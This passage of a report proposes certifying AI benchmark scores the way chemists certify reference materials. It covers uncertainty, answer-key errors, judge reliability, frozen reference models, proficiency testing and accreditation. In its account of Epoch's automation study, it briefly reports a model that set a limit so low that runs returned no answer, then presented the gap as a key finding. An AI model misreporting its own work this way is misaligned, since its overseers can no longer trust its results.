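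For benchmark accuracy, NIST averages the scores and counts only the variation between attempts at the same question. For generalised accuracy, it also fits a *generalised linear mixed model*. In the simplest version, the log-odds that an AI system answers a question correctly equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. The statistician treats the difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates them from all the systems' answers together. A system's generalised accuracy is its predicted success averaged over the whole curve, not just over the questions in the test. On GPQA-Diamond, this produced about the same scores as plain averaging, with narrower intervals.

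The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version assumes that a question that is hard for one system is hard for all, which would not hold for systems with unusual patterns of strength. NIST notes that the method gives evaluators some ways to check its assumptions, and that these checks can expose faults in a benchmark's design.

The method also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A set of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. One task used word problems about small tables of data, and the other asked whether logical arguments were valid. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table task, while on the logic task they were more likely to change their answer to the same question. To narrow the uncertainty, an evaluator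 would mainly add questions to the table task and repeat attempts to the logic task.

Accuracy on a benchmark's own questions is safer to certify than accuracy on the wider set they are meant to represent. Anyone with the questions and the model can reproduce it, and with enough attempts its uncertainty is tiny. But buyers hardly ever care about 500 particular questions rather than the wider set. A public body could certify performance on the wider set only if it had defined that set and drawn the questions from it at random, much as chemists test vials from across a whole lot. Benchmark authors more often write or collect whatever questions they can, so there is no defined set to sample from.

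### Errors that more questions do not remove

Everything so far assumes the answer key is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The official answer was incorrect or physically impossible in 16 of them. The reviewers dropped 11 more during later work, some because they were ill-posed or self-contradictory. They had chosen text-only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere in the exam.

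With 16 wrong answers in a 100-question key, a physicist who answered every question correctly would score 84 per cent. The errors lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model would have got more of those questions right. If two models' true accuracies are 95 and 75 per cent, their scores fall to about 80 and 63, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 17. Doubling the number of questions would not help, because the new answers would presumably contain errors at the same rate. A chemist would call this a bias and correct it before issuing a certificate.

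Few benchmarks have gone through an outside check of this kind. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the latest results from Epoch AI, a research group that reviews other people's benchmarks. Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others. Checking answer keys is dull, expensive work that earns researchers little credit, so a public institute might do more good by checking them than by writing new questions.

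Many tests have no answer key, and another language model grades the answers instead. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) works out how reliable such grading can be. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. The conventional minimum is 0.8. Part of the error comes from judges that favour particular systems, and equals σ²/m, where σ² is the variance due to this favouritism and m is the number of judges. Adding questions does not reduce this part of the error, because a judge that favours long answers will keep favouring a long-winded system.

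Reliability with a single judge therefore has a ceiling. The estimated probability that this ceiling reaches 0.8 was 0 per cent for MT-Bench and 2 per cent for AlpacaEval 2, two widely used tests of chatbots. On three of the four benchmarks in the study, two judges with 30 questions were more reliable than one judge could be with any number of questions. The ceiling also depends on which models are eligible to be judges, so a certificate would have to list the eligible models. NIST and CDC guarded against a similar problem by each measuring the cholesterol serum.

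The wording of a prompt is another source of error. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models working as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The agents often coped with real technical failures, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded the request without changing its meaning. Suppose that equally sensible wordings of a prompt shift a model's score with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Combining this with the 1.8 points from the choice of questions gives √(1.8² + 2.5²), or about 3.1, and the certificate would read 80 ± 6.

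A certifier could eliminate the 2.5 points by fixing one wording, as the Rockwell procedure fixes the cone, but the certified value would then be precise only for a prompt that hardly any customer will type. It seems better to draw the wordings from a defined set and include the variation between them in the stated uncertainty, even though the result looks less impressive.

NIST has not yet worked out how to quantify the uncertainty of its own more complicated measures. Its pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, combined many indicators into an index called CoRIx, and NIST listed capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through the calculation as future development.

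NIST has drafted a guide to voluntary good practice for simpler tests, AI 800-2. It recommends that evaluators document their settings, quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also says they should consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. The draft names random variation in a model's answers and the choice of questions as two sources of uncertainty, and warns that the statistical analysis may miss the effect of the prompt's format. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the international network's guide still cited the draft.

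The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and have evaluators run every task several times, vary the prompts and report how much the results change. They also found that errors in the answer key particularly distort an agent's score for predicting its own failures. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers used only tasks with verified keys in a customer-service benchmark, this score improved for almost every agent.

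### When the reference behaves unlike the real thing

A correct value with a correctly stated uncertainty can still mislead a laboratory if the reference material is not commutable, meaning that some analysers respond to it differently than to patient samples. Suppose freeze-drying changes a serum in a way that disturbs one make of analyser. The serum's certified cholesterol value is 200 milligrams per decilitre, but this analyser reads 190, even though it reads fresh blood correctly. The technician trusts the certificate and raises all results by about 5 per cent, so a patient whose cholesterol is 200 now gets a result of about 210. If another hospital uses a make that the processing does not affect, the two hospitals will now get the same result for the reference material but different results for any given patient.

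To check whether a reference material is commutable for two analysers, chemists run it and a few dozen fresh patient samples on both, then plot one analyser's results against the other's. The material is commutable if its result falls among those of the patient samples on the plot.

In the AI version, test questions correspond to the processed serum, and the work that buyers want done corresponds to patients' blood. The models correspond to the analysers, since each model produces results on both the questions and the work. A test is commutable if models that score alike on it also do about equally well at the work.

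Models with similar benchmark scores can perform differently on real work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then gave both models tasks from Epoch's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

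*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of this study. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. The score was the percentage of criteria met, and Epoch would apply the same criteria to a human employee. A score of 100 would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

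Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do useful work. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, their designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, and developers sometimes train models for them. In the study, the models did better at clearly defined jobs such as coding than at those that needed judgement.

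This is good evidence that models that tie on an index may not perform equally well on a particular employer's work. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the tasks were few and came from one small research organisation. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the average reflects performance on tasks that are still hard for models.

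A larger benchmark of work tasks ranks the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, which they prepared with 14 specialist firms. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it poor at software engineering. "Real work" is as loosely defined a measurand as "reasoning". Chemists accept that commutability holds only for the procedures they have studied, and an AI certifier would likewise have to specify the kind of work as well as the models.

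Part of the trouble is that an index averages over very different abilities. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering portion. A software company would have done better to look at the software engineering score.

A certifier could copy the chemists' check. It would give perhaps 20 models the test and a set of graded tasks from a named job, then see whether the two scores were related in the same way for all of them. If a model fell far from the others on a plot of the two scores, the test would be misleading for that model. The main expense would be grading the work by hand, and the certifier would need to repeat the check when new kinds of model appeared.

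Exams designed for people offer no short cut to a certified value for AI. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* ranks 18 Vietnamese exams by how difficult they were for students and for each model. For its best-known case, the model Qwen3.5-27B, the rank correlation was 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The hardest exam for students was mathematics in 2025, with an average mark of 4.78 out of 10, and Qwen3.5-27B got 10. With only 18 exams, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. But in NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, too, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Decades of evidence that an exam predicts how well people will do a job are therefore of little use in predicting how well a model that passes it will do that job.

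### One try or every try

A gap between scores and usefulness can also come from the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a success required being right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. For the weakest model, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently was 80 points.

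Arithmetic explains some of this fall. If a model has a 97 per cent chance of being right on every try, and its mistakes are independent, it will get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time and sixteen in a row only 61 per cent. The lower figure does not contradict the higher one because they are different measurands, and which is more useful depends on the job. Someone who checks each answer can accept 97 per cent on a single try, but a company that wants to process invoices unsupervised needs to know how often the model gets a whole batch right.

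The Princeton researchers make a related point about an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If it fails on the same 30 per cent of tasks each time, its owner can give those tasks to a person. If it fails on different tasks every day, the owner has to check everything. The certificate would be the same in both cases unless it reported consistency separately.

The exam also shows why the wider set needs a definition. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to a reader. These criteria suit their purpose of finding weak spots, but they mean that 85.8 per cent does not estimate how consistently the best models handle easy questions in general. The models would almost certainly do better on easy questions chosen at random.

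### The case for a narrow value

Critics of benchmarks can fairly say that a certificate would make some of these problems worse. Keller and colleagues warn that evaluators already generalise results beyond the test setting without justification, and a government's name on a score might encourage buyers to do the same. A model with a certified score of 80 per cent on a safety test could easily be advertised as 80 per cent safe. The international network adds that automatic grading leads evaluators to test what a machine can score, which may be only a proxy for what they want to know. Certification would favour the same kinds of test, because they are the easiest to reproduce.

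But cholesterol is a stand-in too. Doctors measure it because they want to prevent heart attacks, and NIST's certificate doesn't cover heart attacks. Medical researchers established that link separately by following large groups of people for years, and they could combine their studies only because different laboratories measured cholesterol in comparable ways. The work could be divided the same way for AI. CAISI still lists as an open question whether tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and researchers will find it hard to answer while every evaluator's score means something different. A narrow measurand that stays the same for several years would help them even before anyone knows what it predicts.

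The certificate's name for the value should be no broader than what the test measured. "Percentage of 500 listed programs in which the model found the known security flaw, with these tools and one hour per program" is clumsy, but a buyer is unlikely to mistake it for a measure of safety. The certificate could also list unsupported uses of the value, including any job for which nobody has checked commutability.

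Even from a narrow test, a regulator would learn more from a high score than from a low one. A model that finds 80 per cent of the flaws can find flaws in software, unless it had seen the answers beforehand. If it finds only 10 per cent, the prompt may have been poor, or attackers may rely on skills that the test does not measure. A regulator could reasonably use high scores to decide which models need closer examination, but should not exempt a model because of a low score.

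## Checking evaluators with frozen reference models

An evaluator can check its own harness by running a fixed model on a narrow test and comparing the result with that model's certified score, though a buyer would learn little from the score itself.

No public body appears to have issued a reference model of this kind. NIST's news page for CAISI (renamed CAISSI by November 2026) lists guidance documents and assessments of particular models, but no certified reference model. The scheme described here is therefore a proposal, though its calculations come from chemistry and government institutes have already tried parts of it in joint exercises.

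### From a published score to a pass or fail

A public body would start with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It would publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, so that evaluators could confirm they had an unaltered copy. It would then run the model on a stated test many times, preferably on several kinds of hardware and in two laboratories, and issue a certificate giving the average score, its expanded uncertainty and all the settings.

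*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, ran ten models through a common harness that standardises nine settings as far as each test allows, while leaving the questions and answer keys unchanged. The harness also saves each raw answer, the part the software extracted for marking, the score on every question and the rate of invalid responses. A public body should publish the same records for its reference model. An evaluator that failed to reproduce the certified score could then compare its records question by question to see where its results began to differ.

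Chemists have two standard formulas for deciding whether a difference is too large. Let x be the laboratory's result and X the assigned value. The *z-score* is

z = (x − X) / σ

where σ is the spread that the organiser of the comparison is willing to accept among competent laboratories. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network of analytical chemists, gives the usual limits. A z-score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, one beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable. The other formula uses the expanded uncertainties of the two results, U_x and U_X:

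E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²)

An E_n with a magnitude above 1 counts as a failure.

Suppose the certificate gives 62.0 ± 1.5 and an evaluator gets 56.0 ± 2.5. The difference is −6.0 and the denominator is √(2.5² + 1.5²), or 2.92, so E_n is about −2.1. If both uncertainties were correct, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 25,000 checks. The evaluator should find the fault before it tests a client's model.

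If the organiser had set σ at 2.5 points, the z-score would be −2.4, which is only a warning. The verdicts differ because E_n checks the result against the accuracy the evaluator claimed, while z checks whether it is close enough to be useful. An evaluator that claimed an uncertainty of ± 8 would pass with an E_n of −0.7, although its z-score would still be −2.4. A licensing office that looked only at E_n would reward evaluators for claiming large uncertainties. It should also use z, and set σ according to how large an error would change its decisions.

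ISO, the international standards body, sees advantages in setting the assigned value and the pass mark independently of the participants' results. This matters for AI because many evaluators use the same free software. If the assigned value were the average of their scores and most of them had the same bug, the one evaluator with a working harness would fail.

Both sides use the same questions, so the choice of questions doesn't add uncertainty to the comparison. If an evaluator reported the wider interval that applies to all similar questions, E_n would be smaller and a real fault could be missed.

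### What happened when government institutes compared results

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot exercise from October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on two public benchmarks. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, including some questions that the text does not answer. The US institute also ran a test in fourteen languages. The institutes had no certified value to check their results against, so they could compare them only with one another's.

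| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning.

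The network did not define its ± figures, but on GSM8K they match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 questions, so doubling them gives approximate expanded uncertainties. If the US result had been the certified value, Singapore's first result would have had an E_n of about −3.3, and Singapore could have discovered the problem alone on the first day. The UK result would have been borderline, at about −1.0. These uncertainties are probably too wide because the institutes used the same questions, so the remaining gap of 1.6 points may deserve an explanation too.

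The gaps on SQuAD2.0 were larger, although nobody had made a mistake. The US team had spent extra time improving its prompt and scored 9.4 points higher than the UK team, which used a simple one. A frozen reference model would have shown that the two harnesses differed, but not whether the cause was a bug or a choice.

An evaluator could distinguish bugs from the effects of its chosen settings by running the reference model twice. The first run would follow the certificate's settings exactly, so a wrong score would mean a bug. The second would use the evaluator's normal settings, and the change in score would show how much those settings help or hurt this model. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would want both scores, because an evaluator whose normal settings lower the reference model's score by nine points is probably underestimating its clients' models as well.

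Later exercises were larger but revealed less about differences between institutes. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which examined whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). According to Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, the exercise used the models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, and its lessons included that scoring is subjective and translations are imperfect.

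*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) reports the third exercise, which tested models working as agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, while other institutes translated the tasks and graded the results, so this part did not compare harnesses. In the other part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open-weight models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). They began with a common baseline of ten attempts per task to check that their set-ups matched, which is very close to a frozen-model check. But the report gives scores by model, not by institute. It also does not name the models, so a private evaluator cannot repeat the runs and compare results.

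Each institute then varied some of the settings. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, mattered most. When it rose from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent, while the other's changed much less. Seah and colleagues think the difference came from two other settings, which stopped the second model from choosing very unlikely words. A certificate that stated the temperature but left out these settings would be incomplete.

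The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file as encrypt.txt when its real name was encrypt.py, and four out of ten attempts failed as a result. If a public body certified a score before fixing that error, an evaluator that corrected the file name might get a higher score than the certified one and fail the check. The public body would have to fix the test before certifying a score.

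In July 2026 the UK and US institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It covers 41 tasks in which the model must exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and a simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the browser tasks and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published a single set of figures, so readers cannot tell how closely they agreed. The 2024 pilot remains the clearest published evidence of how far competent government teams can differ on the same model.

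### The network's guide for private evaluators

The network turned its members' experience into written advice. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports that a preliminary consensus came from a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The full guide for third-party evaluators followed in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul.

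Much of the guide would help an evaluator work out why it failed a reference check. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep complete logs of the model's work and any automatic grading, and to record the model version, the company hosting it, the exact code version and every setting. It also asks them to start with small runs. The guide suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the test and reporting results from the rest, to keep tuning separate from reporting.

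The guide says evaluators should investigate "substantial discrepancies" from published scores but does not define the term. Published scores often lack a usable uncertainty, so E_n would be hard to apply to them. A certified score would solve this problem.

The guide does not cover tests of agents, although these are among the tests where harnesses matter most. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names agents as a priority for the network's next guidance.

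### Why the reference model cannot learn the test

A frozen model no longer learns, so the test questions can be public. It does not matter much if the model saw some of them in training before the public body froze it, because its certified score and the evaluator's score would be too high by the same amount and could still be compared.

Old tests that are no longer useful for ranking new models can still be used to check evaluators. The institutes in the 2024 pilot thought that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for current models, but used them anyway because they were studying the testing process. However, if the reference model scores 99 per cent on a test, the check can detect faults that lower the score but hardly any that raise it.

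Internet access would undermine this protection. An agent that can search the web may find the answers there, and the web changes even if the agent's weights do not. The reference model should therefore run offline or with a saved copy of the pages it needs.

### Faults that the check would miss

A reference model tests a harness only near its own level of ability. In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the most serious result on the browser tasks was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. If an evaluator's harness failed to record arbitrary code execution, it would still reproduce Kimi K3's certified score exactly, but it would seriously understate the abilities of a stronger model.

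Limits on effort can cause the same problem. In the third joint exercise, both models gained little from using more than about a million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. A harness that stopped every attempt at a million tokens would therefore pass a check with either model. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models might benefit from more tokens, and the same harness would then cut them off.

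Several reference models of different strengths would help, but the strongest models are often closed. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. If Kimi K3 were the strongest reference, evaluators' testing of the later steps would go largely unchecked.

A public body could ask a developer for permission to use a closed model, but evaluators would normally have to reach it through the developer's computers. Developers withdraw old models, which would make the certificate useless. Evaluators might also get a degraded copy without noticing.

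Downloading the weights avoids these problems, but Llama-3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at its usual precision, so a small firm would probably rent access to a hosted copy instead. If that copy were degraded, the firm could fail the check even with a perfect harness. A passing check could also miss problems, because the client's model may run on another company's computers.

### Noise from the hardware

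The same weights can give different answers on different computers, even when the model always picks the most probable next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the type and number of chips and with how many requests the computer processes together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ.

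In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by running a small reasoning model on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the twelve set-ups was about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and about 1 point on a test of 500 maths problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, these figures fell to zero and 0.12 points.

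A public body should therefore not certify a single-run score on a very short test. Even on the longer test, a standard deviation of 1 point means an expanded uncertainty of about 2 points for one run, more than the ± 1.5 on the imaginary certificate. Averaging ten independent runs would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.6. The runs have to be independent because repeating one on the same machine with no randomness may give the same rounding errors. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with some randomness in the choice of tokens, or a single run without randomness in 32-bit arithmetic.

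*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that may lead to a better solution. It gives results identical to the last bit on different types of chip. With such a method, a public body could publish the exact text that the reference model should produce for each prompt, and an evaluator could look for the first word that differed. This would be a much stricter check than comparing averages, but it would work only if the evaluator used the certificate's prompts and settings.

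### Samples that the evaluator does not recognise

An evaluator that knows it is testing the reference model can take special care, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors measured more accurately when someone might check their work. It can assign its best engineer, repeat any run that looks odd and stop when the score matches the published value. It could also copy that value into its report.

A *proficiency test* makes copying harder. Several laboratories measure the same thing, and the organiser compares their results with an assigned value, which it can keep secret until everyone has reported. For AI, the organiser could take an open-weight model, train it slightly further to change its scores, and measure the new version privately. It would then send this version to all the evaluators and publish its own results after the deadline, so the evaluators could copy only one another's results.

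The evaluators would still know they were being tested. To prevent this, a licensing office could have a cooperating developer submit the reference model as an ordinary product and pay the normal fee. The model would need to be disguised, because it may reveal its origin through its style or when asked what it is. These hidden checks would also be expensive, so they would probably have to be occasional.

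A proficiency test could examine grading separately from the rest of the harness. ISO allows the test item to be a data set, so an organiser could send laboratories finished transcripts that experts had already graded. This would be useful because, in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, two language models used as graders disagreed with human graders on about 23 and 28 per cent of the agent tasks. The experts' grades would need an uncertainty too. In a later joint evaluation of data leaks, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) noted that opinions about a task and its context can differ, which makes both human and automatic grading inconsistent.

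Proficiency tests are only occasional, and a harness can develop a fault the day after one. The IUPAC Gold Book, the chemists' standard dictionary, warns in its entry on *proficiency testing* that taking part does not replace a laboratory's internal quality control. An evaluator would therefore need both the occasional secret sample and a published reference model that it could run every week.

### What accreditation would add

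Accreditation could make these checks a regular duty. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French national accreditation body Cofrac, lists ISO/IEC 17025 as the standard required of testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17043 of organisers of proficiency tests, and ISO 17034 of producers of reference materials. In the AI scheme, these standards would apply respectively to the evaluator, the organiser of the comparison, and the public body that issued the frozen model.

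Under ISO/IEC 17025, assessors examine a laboratory's staff, methods, records and statements of uncertainty. The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist, usually through proficiency tests. It must act on poor results, and the accreditor can see whether it did. Accreditation covers named tests, so an evaluator might be accredited to run a particular hacking test but not to judge AI safety in general. ISO/IEC 17043 would require the organiser of the proficiency tests, among other things, to have access to statistical expertise.

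No language-model evaluator appears to have ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for that work yet, though one may exist. The nearest cases are in neighbouring fields. ANAB (2026), a US accreditation body, accredited an NVIDIA laboratory that inspects the safety of robots and other physical AI systems, but under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* reports that a French firm obtained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for evaluations in biometrics, digital identity and cybersecurity. This suggests that the standard can fit tests of software that recognises people, in which the evaluator, as with language models, runs a system on a set of samples and counts the errors.

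An accreditor could begin assessing AI evaluators without a frozen reference model, but it would have to rely more on paperwork and interviews. A first reference model need not be expensive. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that when researchers reran models on tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, most of their results matched the official records. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot got GSM8K scores within 1.6 points of one another. To turn that work into a certificate, they would mainly need to repeat the runs on different hardware, define their uncertainties and promise to keep the files available for several years.

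## Published reference data that private laboratories already use

Public bodies already issue reference data for testing software in at least three fields: encryption, genome sequencing and numerical calculation. Private laboratories and software companies run the tests themselves and compare their results with the public body's established answers. Genome sequencing is the closest parallel to AI because much of the software being tested was trained on the reference data.

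### Encryption: new questions for every test

A cryptographic algorithm is an exact procedure for scrambling, signing or fingerprinting data. SHA-256, for example, turns the letters "abc" into a 64-character string beginning with ba7816bf, and every correct program produces the same string. Programmers sometimes implement these procedures incorrectly, so the United States and Canada have run a joint testing scheme since 1995.

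NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes how a vendor gets a cryptographic program validated. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tells NIST's server what the program can do, such as which message lengths it accepts. The server then generates matching inputs, known as *test vectors*. The laboratory runs the program on these inputs and returns the outputs, so NIST never receives the program itself. If the server finds all the outputs correct, the laboratory can have the program listed as validated.

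According to NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, anyone can test their programs on a demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. The software that generates the test vectors and checks the answers is also public, as *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators* (2022). Publishing this much does little harm here, though it would ruin most exams, because the server produces new inputs for each test and the only practical way to get them all right is to carry out the algorithm correctly, which is what the buyer wants.

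Test vectors can't catch every fault. If a bug affects one input in 1,000, a test with 1,000 random inputs has a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. If it affects one in a billion, the test will almost certainly miss it. NIST therefore tries to generate "interesting test cases" instead of relying on chance. Some faults don't change the output, as when a program gives correct answers but leaks the secret key through the time it takes to calculate them.

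NIST never sees the program, so it also depends on the laboratory to test the product the vendor actually sells. An AI evaluator would have a similar duty, since a developer could submit one model for testing and sell another.

### The queue for human review

Government agencies buy cryptographic modules, such as chips or software libraries, which must meet requirements beyond having correct algorithms. A private laboratory tests each module against these requirements and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which the two governments also run. Reviewers there comment on the report and eventually issue a certificate. This part of the scheme has had a long queue for years.

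The CMVP began accepting modules under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. By February 2024 only 19 had completed validation, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The CMVP then agreed to provisionally validate any module submitted before January 2024. Lawlor (2025), who works at a testing laboratory, reported in slides for an OpenSSL conference that this had not shortened the wait much. He counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and about 15 people to handle them. Seven validations were issued in August and September. The plan was to cut the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by the middle of 2026, partly through narrower reviews of some simpler modules.

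NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 26 November 2026 has 181 modules, 23 per cent fewer than Lawlor counted. It gives details for 173 of them:

| Stage on 26 November 2026 | Modules |
|---|---|
| Waiting for review to begin | 13 |
| Fee payment in progress | 3 |
| Under review | 69 |
| Comments with the CMVP | 20 |
| Comments with the laboratory | 51 |
| Waiting for resubmission | 13 |
| Final steps | 4 |

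Nine of the 13 modules waiting for review had joined that stage since 28 October. The other four, all from the chip maker SK hynix, had been there since 2025. So the wait for a reviewer has become short for most vendors, and many of the remaining delays come from laboratories and vendors. The whole process is still slow. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reported that SafeLogic, a software company, submitted a module on 19 May 2026. The module's algorithms already had their certificates, but more than six months later it was still at the comment stage.

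Delays in validation now harm vendors more than they used to. NIST explained in an earlier notice that after 21 September 2026 agencies could use modules validated under the previous standard only in existing systems. A vendor still waiting for validation may therefore be unable to sell to an agency that is building a new system.

NIST's *ACVP Protocol* (2024) states that automated testing is meant to let validation keep pace with industry development, so that vendors can quickly release products with security fixes. The scheme has come much closer to this goal for algorithms, which a server can check, than for modules, which need a human reader. An AI licensing office would probably face the same split. It could score a test automatically on the day a model arrived, but if a reviewer took six months to assess the accompanying report, the developer might already have replaced the model.

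### Genomes: a reference that software can learn

A sequencing machine reads a person's DNA in fragments. A program called a *variant caller* then finds where that DNA differs from a standard human genome. If the program misses one of these differences, called variants, a doctor may miss the cause of a disease.

NIST hosts the Genome in a Bottle consortium, which issues references for testing this process. According to NIST, the consortium has characterised seven genomes: one pilot sample (HG001) and two families of father, mother and son, one Ashkenazi Jewish and one Han Chinese. A laboratory can buy a vial of DNA and download a matching truth file, which lists the person's known variants and marks the regions of the genome where the consortium is confident in its answers.

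The laboratory sequences the DNA, runs its variant caller and compares the results with the truth file inside the confident regions. It needs special software for the comparison, because there is often more than one correct way to write down the same variant. Precision is the share of reported variants that are real, and recall is the share of real variants that the caller reported. The usual summary is their harmonic mean:

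F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Small differences in such scores matter because a genome is so large. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Genomic Analysis with DeepVariant 1.0* (Carroll and Chang, 2020), 99.1 per cent accuracy means about 73,000 errors in one genome, and 99.4 per cent means about 46,000.

DeepVariant, Google's variant caller, arranges overlapping DNA fragments as an image, and a neural network classifies the image as showing zero, one or two copies of a variant. The network needs millions of correctly labelled examples, and Google takes the labels from the Genome in a Bottle consortium's truth files. When the consortium extended its confident regions from 85 to 92 per cent of the genome, Google added the new regions to the training data for the most common type of sequencing, which cut errors by 11 per cent.

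But the same seven genomes are now used for both training and testing, which can break the chemists' rule against calibrating and validating with the same material. A high score on a genome in the training data may partly reflect memorization of that genome.

### What the precisionFDA challenges found

The US Food and Drug Administration's precisionFDA platform has held two public contests with Genome in a Bottle. In 2016 entrants analysed HG001, whose truth file was public, and HG002, the Ashkenazi son, whose file was not. The organisers found no clear sign that methods had over-fitted to HG001, meaning that they were tuned to its peculiarities rather than to genomes in general. But the truth files covered only the easier parts of the genome.

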